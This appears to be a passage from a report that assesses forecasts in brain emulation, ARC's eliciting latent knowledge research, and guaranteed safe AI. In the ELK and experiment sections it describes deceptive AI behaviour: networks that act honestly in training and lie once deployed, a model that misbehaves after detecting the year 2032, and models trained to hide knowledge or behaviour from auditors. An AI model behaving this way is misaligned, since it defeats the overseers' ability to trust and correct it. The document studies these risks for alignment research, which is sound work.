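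### One cubic millimetre of mouse

The largest functional map of mammalian brain tissue comes from MICrONS, a US government-funded programme that published its main results in April 2025. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. They then cut roughly a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 26,000 slices, imaged the slices in under six months and reconstructed the wiring.

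MICrONS resembles a trial that Sandberg and Bostrom called potentially feasible in the near term. They wanted to trace about a hundred neurons through ten cubic millimetres of visual cortex, follow their inputs back to the relay station between the eye and the cortex, and use the circuit to explain why some cells respond to edges at a particular angle. They also suggested recording the cells' activity first. MICrONS mapped far more neurons in a tenth of the volume, but it did not reach the relay station. Its researchers also built a model that predicts how cells respond to new videos, but they trained it on recordings of the cells' activity instead of deriving it from the wiring, so it is a simulation.

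The MICrONS researchers used transmission electron microscopes. Sandberg and Bostrom had doubted that anyone could scale up this method, because the slices are so fragile. MICrONS solved the problem by collecting the slices on a tape with holes for the electron beam, a solution the roadmap mentions in passing.

The table scales the image data up by volume. The neuron counts are separate estimates, because neuron density varies across brain regions.

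| | MICrONS sample | Whole mouse brain | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume (cubic millimetres) | 1 | about 440 | about 1.4 million |
| Neurons | about 84,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | about 500 million | about 220 billion | more than 100 trillion |
| Image data | 1.6 petabytes | 0.7 exabytes | 2.2 zettabytes |

A whole mouse brain is about 440 times the size of the MICrONS sample, and a human brain is about 3,200 times the size of a mouse's. At the speed of the MICrONS project, imaging a mouse brain would take about two centuries and a human brain about 700,000 years, so both would require faster machines and many more of them. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the mouse connectome to take another 10 to 15 years.

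Eon's schedule is much shorter. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about March 2028. That date has not arrived. To meet it, Eon would need either a map of the whole mouse brain years before others expect one, or a model that fills in most of the wiring from general rules. Such a model would not emulate any particular mouse.

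### Ten years to a human brain

Dates like Eon's have a precedent. In July 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, told the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford that building a human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". He led the Blue Brain Project, which was then using a supercomputer to model a small column of rat cortex containing about 10,000 neurons.

His claim did not specify how faithful the result had to be. By size alone, Eugene Izhikevich had already achieved it in 2005. The roadmap describes his simulation as having 100 billion neurons and a quadrillion synapses, as many as the roadmap assumes for a human brain. It ran on 27 processors and took 50 days to simulate one second. To save memory, the program regenerated the connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. The simulation was a useful test of computing methods, but it did not model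 any particular person's brain.

Markram's idea became the basis of the Human Brain Project, which the European Union selected for a planned budget of about €1 billion. *The fly in the digital machine* (2026) recounts that the project began in 2013 with a promise to simulate a human brain within a decade, that 750 neuroscientists signed an open letter against it the next year, and that it ended in 2023 without reaching its goal. The 2013 promise had already moved the deadline from 2019 to 2023, since the first promise, made in 2009, also allowed ten years.

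In 2015, after an outside review, the project replaced its leadership and moved towards building shared tools for neuroscience. Its results include a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain, an online platform for data and simulations, and computers with brain-inspired chips. Doctors also began testing models of individual patients' brains to help plan epilepsy surgery. Markram's own group published a reconstruction of about 31,000 rat neurons in 2015, less than a millionth of the number in a human brain. The group's software placed the connections by statistical rules rather than copying them from a scanned animal.

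The Human Brain Project is labeled "changed" because it adopted new goals eight years before its end date. The change came from a dispute over management and scientific priorities, so it is weak evidence about whether simulating a human brain is possible. The project did useful work under the new goals, but they did not include the simulated brain that had justified the original budget.

### Forecasting emulation as a whole

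Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model simulates many possible histories of brain emulation, each with its own values for computing power, funding, scanning and neuroscience. In each history, emulation arrives when the last requirement is met. The model's probability of emulation before a given year is the share of histories in which it arrives before that year.

Two invented histories show the calculation.

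| | Enough affordable computing | Scanning ready | Neuroscience ready | Emulation arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History A | 2041 | 2048 | 2055 | 2055 |
| History B | 2070 | 2045 | 2050 | 2070 |

In history A, computers are powerful enough 14 years early. If their performance per dollar grows tenfold every 6.4 years, the slower of the roadmap's two trends, they are about 150 times more powerful than necessary by 2055. The first emulation could then run very fast or in many copies almost at once. Sandberg found that such overshoots can be extreme and recommended monitoring the field early. In history B, computing is the last obstacle, and society would probably see emulations of larger and larger animals first.

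Sandberg's main result was a significant chance of emulation before 2064, if emulation is feasible. Emulation tended to arrive early in scenarios where a coarse model of the brain was enough, and late in those where computing power was scarce. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* puts the probability at about 50% by 2064, though it credits the figure to the 2008 roadmap, apparently by mistake.

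The model cannot be more reliable than its inputs, and neuroscience has no long price series like the one for computers. Running more simulated histories makes the result more precise but adds no evidence about when researchers will be able to work out a synapse's behaviour from its image.

Later reviews have mostly split the problem into parts. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* separates scanning from "functionalization", turning a scan into a working model. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation "a few decades away". The two are not independent, because the memo relies mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 report, and one of that report's writers works at the Allen Institute. If they are right, human emulations will come too late to help with the first AGI unless AGI is also decades away or AI greatly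 speeds up neuroscience.

Cost forecasts are easier to check. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects that the cost of mapping will fall towards $1 per neuron by 2030, and uses budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. At the present $100 per neuron, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion. From 1986 to 2025, the cost fell tenfold about every 18 years on average. To reach $1 by 2030, it would have to fall tenfold every two and a half years. Mammalian neurons are also harder to trace than those of young zebrafish. The projection depends on a sudden drop in cost, which automated proofreading could produce.

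Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic about small brains. For animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies, small fish and bees, they think a faithful emulation is increasingly plausible, "potentially within the decade", for a few hundred million dollars at most. Sandberg and Bostrom had already judged that the computers of 2008 could emulate a honey bee, which has 950,000 neurons. They considered only the hardware, while the 2025 estimate also has to account for measurements that are still missing. The 2025 estimate is conditional on funding, and its timeline starts when the money is provided.

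## Eliciting latent knowledge: stated hopes and five years of results

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even where people cannot check the answer. Unlike a faithful brain emulation, which would think in human concepts and could tell researchers what it knew, a neural network may represent the world in ways that match no human concept, and ordinary training gives it no particular reason to report what it has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano had founded earlier that year. They left aside agency, corrigibility and decision theory, which MIRI had worked on, because they thought this narrower problem might contain much of the difficulty of alignment.

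### The guarded diamond

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The AI that runs it considers many sequences of actions. A neural network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each one, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast people would rate best. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the predicted video. A plan that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake would get a high rating.

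More cameras would help for a while, but a capable enough AI might find plans that fool all of them. Christiano and colleagues instead looked for the missing information inside the predictor. To forecast the video correctly after a theft, the predictor must in some sense have inferred that the theft happens. They imagined adding a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they were sure of the answer, then hope it would also answer truthfully on harder ones.

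A reporter could pass this training in two ways. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of objects and where they are. A **direct translator** searches the predictor's points for the diamond and reports where it is. A **human simulator** works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer.

| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
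|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training scene correctly, so training error can't distinguish the honest translator from the human simulator. If the people who label the scenes make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and scores better than the translator. People can't fix this by adding the third scene to the training data, because they would label it wrongly.

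### A fix, and the thief who defeats it

ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a possible world in which it would produce a reporter that gives a plainly wrong answer despite having the information to answer correctly. The method fails if the breaker can describe even one such world, however unlikely. ARC chose this strict standard because a method that works on today's systems might fail soon after AI overtakes people, when there may be little time to find another. The method must also add only slightly to the computing power needed to train the AI.

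Several of the builder's proposals add a penalty to the reporter's training:

total loss = answer error + λ × penalty,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The two reporters make the same answer error, so training favours whichever has the smaller penalty. The builder has to find something that a human simulator needs more of than a translator does.

One candidate is how long the reporter waits. If the predictor works through the future in order, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond. The human simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, because a clue might appear later. For instance, the thief may have put up a fake screen that rips after he has gone. The builder therefore penalises a reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, stops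 it from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work itself.

The breaker answers with a more careful thief, who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond and then steals it only if he is certain that nobody will find out. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though it may still be undetermined whether he will take it. A dishonest reporter can stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time during training, the dishonest reporter gets the smaller penalty, and it will then miss the theft.

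Christiano and colleagues tested other proposals in the same way.

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans secret tampering and labels the result | The planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss | The reporter learns to spot any trick a person could devise, but misses those that use physics unknown to people |
| AI assistants teach people more science | People can label harder scenes correctly | Gradient descent may learn some things far more cheaply than any process people can follow |
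| Penalise complexity | The translator needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of a person | With a large enough predictor, the dictionary is the more complex of the two |
| Penalise reporters that work with many different predictors | A dictionary fits only one predictor | The simulator memorises the right predictor and talks nonsense with any other |
| Penalise inconsistent answers across scenes | A simulator judges each scene separately | The reporter learns to look consistent |

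They did not think every counterexample was conclusive. They described their case against consistency checks as far from watertight, and they could not rule out a set of training questions for which answering honestly would take the least computation. At first they had thought the hard part was finding any penalty that favoured the translator. By the end of 2021 they were no longer sure the problem had a fundamental difficulty, and this was a large part of why they were optimistic about the following year.

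### What ARC said about time

ARC gave no date for solving ELK, and its announcement of the report gave no odds of success. The report includes two dated statements, both about progress in the first year.

Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress, either towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. Even a well-explained failure would therefore have met their forecast. Christiano also gave his own odds, which his co-authors may not have shared. He put perhaps a 50% chance on ELK being solvable in the worst case, and a 25% chance on major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem.

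By the end of 2022, ARC had neither solved the problem nor shown that it was insoluble, but it had a different approach. "Met in part" is a fair label for the shared forecast, though the wording is loose enough that a sympathetic reader could call it met. An overrun ratio would be meaningless because nobody had specified what result would count as completion.

### The 2022 prize

In January 2022, ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to play the builder by submitting a training strategy that survived every counterexample published so far. Any such strategy would earn $5,000, even if ARC could defeat it with a new counterexample. ARC offered up to $50,000 for an approach it had not considered, if that approach was especially promising or required a new idea to defeat.

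ARC first gave four people retroactive prizes totalling $11,000 for existing proposals. The largest, $5,000, went to David Dalrymple, who later designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reported on submissions received by mid-January. ARC had evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of them a total of $70,000.

ARC had received 197 proposals by the end of the contest. Nobody won $50,000, but ARC awarded 32 prizes of between $5,000 and $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The awards totalled $274,000.

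ARC was also willing to pay for ideas it had already considered, new counterexamples and clarifications, because a major purpose of the contest was to help people understand the problem well enough to work on it. The 32 prizes therefore can't be counted as 32 partial solutions. The contest was a successful input milestone because it clearly attracted interest. As evidence about the problem itself, it is closer to a negative result, because nearly two hundred attempts produced no strategy that ARC regarded as a solution.

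### Detecting a change of reason

In its rules, ARC also told entrants that better training data would probably not be enough, and that a solution would require looking inside the network. During 2022 ARC developed its own way of doing this, which it describes in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers would find the usual reason for a network's output, then check whether the same reason applies in a new case. This method would avoid translating the AI's concepts into human ones.

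The diamond in the vault normally looks the same from one frame to the next because light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames, the pictures still match, but only because the thief chose an object that reflects light in the same way. The reason would be different even if the fake were an atom-by-atom replica, since the atoms on the pedestal would not simply have stayed where they were.

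**Mechanistic anomaly detection** is the general form of this check. Let f(x) be some property of a network's output on input x, such as how safe the diamond looks, and let D be a set of trusted examples on which f has the average value E[f]. For a new input x*, the task is to determine how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain how f varies across D, and how much from something new. The method checks how the network processed x*, so x* can count as anomalous even if it looks ordinary.

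ARC hoped that this would also catch deception. A network might predict honestly during training so its developers won't modify it, then give false answers once people rely on it. Its answers would depend on its beliefs about the world during training and on its strategy later, and a detector could flag the change. Developers could then shut the system down and retrain it. ARC acknowledged that this might be too late if a single wrong action could cause a catastrophe.

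All this requires a precise account of what it means to explain a network's behaviour. A proof would be ideal, but nobody expects to prove much about a network with billions of parameters. ARC turned to **heuristic arguments**, which estimate a quantity from stated assumptions and allow later arguments to overturn the estimate. The basic assumption is that two things are unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu, described the aim as defining a mechanistic anomaly mathematically.

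*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later personal account by one of ARC's researchers, illustrates the method with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Ten is 2 × 5 and scores +1, while twelve is 2 × 2 × 3 and scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score. If somebody checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 scores of +1 and 480 of −1, the scores add up to 40.

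- Ordinary sampling divides by the numbers checked: 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04.
- The heuristic method starts by assuming that the scores balance out and are unrelated to one another, so it counts the unchecked numbers as zero: 40 ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004.

The heuristic estimate is better here because the true average is very close to zero. With worse assumptions, the estimate could be badly wrong. ARC's researchers believe that whenever such an estimate fails, there is a structural reason that they could find and add to the argument.

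Sampling assumes that unseen cases resemble the seen ones. This matters for safety because a deceptive network would behave well only in the cases its developers see.

### The second forecast and the obstacles

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, published in December 2022, divided the plan into three tasks: defining heuristic explanations, finding them for real behaviour, and checking whether a new case fits the explanation. ARC expected significant progress on the first and third tasks within six months. It considered the second the main technical risk because it saw no simple reason to think the task was feasible.

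The forecast for the check failed, and by October 2026 more than seven times the forecast period had passed. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned mechanistic anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Its writer could not say how the method would work and doubted that anyone else at ARC could. ARC has put it "mostly on the back burner", though many of his colleagues still think it possible. The warning about finding explanations was sound. Progress on the definition is harder to judge, because ARC has since published useful mathematics but still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

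David Matolcsi, a theoretical researcher who left ARC after a little more than a year, explained the central difficulties and why he had become sceptical in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. In his post on *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he wrote that it is always somewhat unclear when researchers have explained a network's behaviour well enough. ARC had therefore chosen to test explanations on two practical tasks, detecting anomalies and estimating the probability of rare events.

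A useful explanation must also derive some regularities from deeper ones and accept others as plain facts. An explanation that lists separately that apples fall and that pears fall will soon be as unwieldy as the network, but the search for a deeper theory behind every regularity may never end. Optimists reply that gradient descent already balances the two when it trains a network with limited room for separate facts, so a similar search might do the same for explanations. That reply is an analogy, and nobody has shown that searching for explanations this way is computationally feasible.

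Cryptography gives another reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC proposes watching training and recording each new structure as gradient descent adds it. This might avoid the problem, but developers would have to apply the method throughout training.

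*A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC's researchers do not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such a structure and using it to improve an estimate.

### Beating random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a narrower goal with a clear test: estimating a network's average behaviour more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes this shift and calls that year's progress the fastest since 2022.

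The benchmark is random sampling, whose typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs. ARC conjectures that, for any network architecture and any desired precision, some method that works from the weights does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks. It calls this the **matching sampling principle**.

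ARC now has such a method for multilayer perceptrons, the simplest common type of neural network. It calculates how each layer changes the distribution of the inputs by tracking cumulants, which describe the distribution's mean, spread and finer features of its shape. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but makes the estimate more accurate, and the method outperforms sampling for most random settings of the weights. ARC has since worked with the platform AIcrowd on a public contest to improve these estimates, and has developed related methods for problems that involve random products.

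This is the agenda's most concrete output milestone so far. But random networks have learned nothing, and an explanation has to capture the structure that training puts into the weights.

The potential benefit is clearest for rare failures. If an AI fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of an AI that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. His team tested several estimation methods on language models with one to four layers, and Gabriel Wu and Hilton published the results in 2024. Searching for inputs that made the rare output more likely worked best, followed by extrapolating from the networks' internal activity, and both beat plain sampling. The experiments estimated the probability that a small model would produce a particular word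 or word fragment, which is very different from estimating the probability that an AI would attempt a coup.

ARC has assembled a collection of small trained networks called AlgZoo. One has 432 parameters and picks out the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with about 95% accuracy. In August 2026, ARC conceded in a reply in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that it could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. Another commenter claimed to have explained the 432-parameter network exactly, but the code was private, so outsiders could not check the claim.

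### Christiano's new odds

In the post, Christiano announced that he had returned as executive director. He now estimated a roughly 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He was confident that good explanations exist for what neural networks do, but he gave less than even odds to the riskier bet that finding the explanation of a behaviour is not much harder than training a network to produce it.

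This 10% cannot be compared directly with his 50% from 2021, which was his estimate of the chance that a solution to ELK was possible, with no deadline. The 2026 estimate was for a broader programme succeeding in time.

Christiano defended the work, despite its low odds of success, as a backup. He thought there was a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, and that people would then have months or years, not decades, to find an alternative. He estimated that ARC's next few years of work would reduce the total risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These numbers are personal judgements, and critics in the comments thought he was too generous to existing methods.

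He also predicted that if the approach is going to fail, ARC has a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, between February and August 2027. This is a better forecast than those of 2021 and 2022 because readers know when to expect bad news. ARC could improve it by saying beforehand which result would count as failure.

The new programme still faces the original problem. In the same comments, ARC explained that its tools would estimate, for example, the chance that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, rather than report that an AI is trying to take over. That estimate would stay low if the AI could hide its actions even from the investigators. ARC accepted that it would then have to ask about the causes of people's observations and not just the observations themselves, which is the problem posed by the perfect fake diamond.

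### Experiments on models that hide facts

Other researchers have taken a more practical approach to ELK by testing whether they can recover facts from existing language models. They usually use a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity.

Collin Burns and colleagues built an influential early example in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They turned each question into two statements, one answering "yes" and one answering "no". The probe gives these probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

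(p₁ − (1 − p₂))² + min(p₁, p₂)².

The first term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything. The probe is trained without human answers, so it has no labels to imitate. Across six models and ten sets of questions, it was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than the models' direct answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts encouraged a model to answer wrongly.

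But features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. What a person would believe about each statement is just as consistent, so a human simulator could satisfy it. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that many arbitrary features do too. When they randomly added one of two irrelevant words to each question, the probe often learned to detect which word they had added.

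EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a project to find a more reliable method than asking a model what it thinks. In a 2023 study from the group, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Probes could usually still extract the correct answer from the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the performance gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. A simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection flagged untruthful behaviour with a score of 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

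More recent tests use models that deny what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues trained models to act on a secret, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to uncover the secret was usually to write the start of the model's answer and let the model continue, which requires no access to its internals. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models trained with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour that they do not admit to when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that only let it question the model, and several tools that worked well when tested alone did not help it much. These results are a reason for caution about plans that rely on reading a model's internals, including Anthropic's interpretability target for 2027.

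In all these experiments, the researchers had to know the secret to score the results, and they could state it in ordinary words. ELK is hardest when an AI knows something that people cannot check, perhaps because it depends on concepts they lack. A probe trained on human answers could succeed in all these tests by tracking what people believe. The 75% result comes closest to the real problem because it covers harder questions than those in training, but people could still check the answers.

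ARC expected small tests to be comparatively easy. Its 2022 post on anomaly detection proposed toy versions of the vault, including a grid in which a robot and a robber push coloured rocks and a diamond past two cameras. ARC thought ordinary training would probably produce an honest reporter there, because imitating a person would be no simpler than telling the truth. The worst case arises only if the predictor is so complex that imitation is simpler, and experiments on present-day models cannot rule out that future training will produce such a predictor.

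The worst case may also never arise. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that the basic method, training on questions people can answer, might work even for very capable AI. If Wentworth is right that different minds learn similar concepts, translation could stay simple as models grow. In 2026, Christiano estimated a 70–80% chance that existing methods would not break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In that case, better probes and audits could matter more than a general solution to ELK.

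## Guaranteed safe AI before government funding: the staged roadmap and public bets

ARC wants to learn what an AI knows by studying its internal workings, while guaranteed safe AI tries to do without that knowledge. People write a mathematical model of the world and a list of things that must not happen, and the AI may act only if software can prove that its actions would cause none of them in the model. In 2022 David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed an ambitious version called the open agency architecture. He thought building a world model that people could understand was much more plausible than extracting knowledge from a network trained as a single block.

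### A world model, a list of prohibitions and a proof

*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, April 2023) is the fullest plain account of the plan and the only one with a dated roadmap. It draws on discussions with Dalrymple, who proofread the text.

Language models close to human ability would help experts turn scientific knowledge into a formal model, which people would check line by line. The formal model would work at several scales, so it could ignore chemistry when a robot is tidying a room but would have to include reactions that might cause an explosion when a robot is running a chemistry experiment. Other language models would help people state their requirements formally, mostly as prohibitions, such as a ban on raising anyone's risk of death.

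An AI would then practise inside the model by reinforcement learning until it had a good policy, a rule for choosing actions. Before anyone used the policy, software would try to prove a limit on how often it breaks the prohibitions. Scientific theories conflict, and some risks have no obvious probability, so the world model is really a set of models C. The proof has to hold for all of them:

for every model M in C, P_M(the policy breaks a prohibition) ≤ ε.

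Suppose three models of a power grid give the chance of a blackout under some policy as 0.1%, 0.4% and 2%. Someone who trusted the models equally would average these to about 0.8%, but Dalrymple's approach could guarantee only that the chance is at most 2%, the highest of the three estimates. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism supplies mathematics for reasoning about such sets of models.

Dalrymple wanted a stopgap that could protect the world from more dangerous AI while researchers worked on a fuller solution, not a system that humanity could defer to forever. Even so, the plan needs four hypotheses to be true.

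- People can build a world model accurate enough that behaviour proved safe in it is safe in reality, and cheap enough to train an AI in. Dalrymple expected this to be one of the largest scientific projects in history, but to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.
- A manageable list of prohibitions can prevent catastrophe for a few weeks. His comparison was with hearing: nobody has to understand music to know that sound below 80 decibels is safe for the ears.
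- Software can prove useful limits on a trained policy. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but checks on reinforcement-learning agents still worked only in simple environments.
- Training can produce an AI that stops when its time is up, for instance because its reward turns negative afterwards. This would give operators a shutdown timer, which is easier to build than a shutdown button that the AI has no reason to resist.

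Kolly and Segerie called the plan "impossible right now" because writing the world model would take AI that is nearly general. They also thought the leading laboratories would have to stop developing larger models for at least a year. The plan therefore has a narrow window, after AI becomes capable enough to help and before anyone builds a system so dangerous that waiting for the plan is no longer safe.

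### Four stages, as fast as possible

The roadmap describes a case in which "things play out as fast as possible".

| Stage | Date | Time from April 2023 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Early research and small experiments | Third quarter of 2023 | About 5 months | Met in part |
| 2. First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | About 8 months | Changed |
| 3. Formal agreement among laboratories to invest more in the architecture | Late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028 | About 1.5 to 2.7 years, at most 5.7 | Early date missed, final date not yet due |
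| 4. International consortium to build it | By 2029 | About 6 years | Not yet due |

The fast dates are the earliest feasible ones, so this report gives no overrun ratio for them. The outer dates, 2028 and 2029, are closer to targets. Dalrymple wanted a credible consortium by 2029 so that people who favour rapid AI development would not see the architecture as a slowdown.

Only the first stage requires technical results. The other three concern companies, money and institutions, and the last ends with an organisation ready to start building. The roadmap gives no date for a finished world model or a verified policy. A commenter guessed, by intuition and without a calculation, that the simulation would take closer to 60 years than 6, but the roadmap's six years were for assembling the consortium.

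Segerie returned to the roadmap in a review written after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. By then Dalrymple was a programme director at ARIA, the UK government's agency for high-risk research. Segerie judged the project on track except in its technical aspects. In stage 1, ARIA-funded mathematicians were still working on the common formal language for the world model, which he considered perhaps the most important item. Nobody had produced the promised heuristics for the proof software. Language models could more or less write models in PRISM, an existing language for systems that involve chance, but he thought general AI progress would have solved that anyway.

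Segerie considered stage 2 meaningless now that ARIA was paying for the work, and stage 3 "almost here" because Dalrymple had millions in funding and a manifesto with famous co-authors. That is too generous, because the roadmap required laboratories to commit collectively, and a government grant does not show that any company is willing to do so. The manifesto was only one of the conditions the roadmap listed for such an agreement. Segerie had also come to see international coordination as an even bigger bottleneck than he had thought, and he concluded that the plan would probably not succeed in time.

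### The missing prototype

Segerie was most worried that there was still no public prototype after two years. Stage 1 had included a toy "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", to be followed by a model of an electricity grid. He argued that somebody should have built the toy by now if it was simple to build, and that people needed to know if it was not. The lack of a prototype was his main reason for not recommending this kind of agenda to policymakers.

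A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year replied that neither he nor Kosoy had any idea what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario could be. Another commenter suggested it meant running the whole procedure, from world model to proof, in a video game. ARIA later invited proposals for prototypes of that kind.

The dispute makes the game a weaker milestone, since nobody can say whether an undefined prototype is late. The lack of any demonstration is still a shortcoming. A commenter on the 2022 proposal had argued that if the mathematics worked, a much smaller example should show it, and reported that Dalrymple agreed and had one on his list. Kolly and Segerie had advised testing infra-Bayesian simulation before going far into the plan, because they knew of no previous attempt to do it.

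A second reviewer thought most of the technical effort had gone into mathematical foundations, and wanted small prototypes that tested the doubtful parts of the plan. He expected the prototypes to fail and thought that was a reason to build them early. His test case was a robot factory. He did not believe anyone could prove that an AI-run factory was safe, and he thought an AI that could not run one would be of little use. Success at a video game would not have changed his mind much, because factories are far harder.

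### Seventeen names and no deadline

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with 17 authors, defines a wider family of designs that includes the open agency architecture. The paper grew out of the UK's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark found that their ideas were similar.

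Each design has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which must produce a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. The verifier may check the AI itself or only its output, so the guarantee can hold even if nobody understands how the AI works. The proposed uses range from translating software between programming languages to choosing ways of stabilising the climate.

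The paper grades the options for each component.

| Component | Weakest | Intermediate | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, levels 0–5 | None, or a black-box simulator | Causal models that AI helps to write and experts test or audit | Models proved consistent with physics; at level 5, a guarantee that holds in every possible world |
| Specification, levels 0–7 | None, or judges' intuitions | Formal rules for limited properties, some with learned concepts | Everything people want, in every context |
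| Verifier, levels 0–10 | None, or improvised tests | Automated searches for failures, some of which would cover every case if they ran forever | A sound limit on the probability of failure; at level 10, a proof short enough for people to check |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. A level 8 verifier can calculate, after a finite time, how much it has left uncovered. One system may also mix levels, with a rigorous model of its own sensors and a looser model of the people around it.

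The levels rank how much safety an option would provide if it worked, and an option high on the scale may be decades away or impossible. The paper could still have used them to set dated milestones, such as a level 9 verifier for a warehouse robot by 2027, but it sets none, so nobody can judge it late. It suggests that a system in which AI translates mathematics into formal language and proves it "may be realizable in the coming years". It also recommends an "anytime" portfolio, so that some protection is ready whenever dangerous AI arrives, and calls quick partial successes plausible. The 2023 roadmap had asked for a manifesto signed by "legendary names", and Dalrymple got those signatures on this paper.

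### What "soon" meant

Two of the 17, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already made bolder claims. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, September 2023) proposed that AI should write ordinary software together with a proof that it meets its specification. Computer chips, drones and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a valid proof. This relies on proofs being hard to find but easy to check; one existing proof checker, for example, is about 300 lines of Python. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published that December, Tegmark (2023) described the aim as making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics".

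Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that their proposal would "soon be technically feasible". They pointed to a rise in the share of theorems in one formal library that AI could prove, from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. They gave no year for the proposal, but they cited forecasts of AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, and a method for controlling AGI would have to be ready by then.

Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in *Provably Safe AI* in July 2024 that many researchers in the area expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs in about two years, or by mid-2026. That was a good forecast, judging by the counterexample to the unit distance conjecture that OpenAI published in May 2026.

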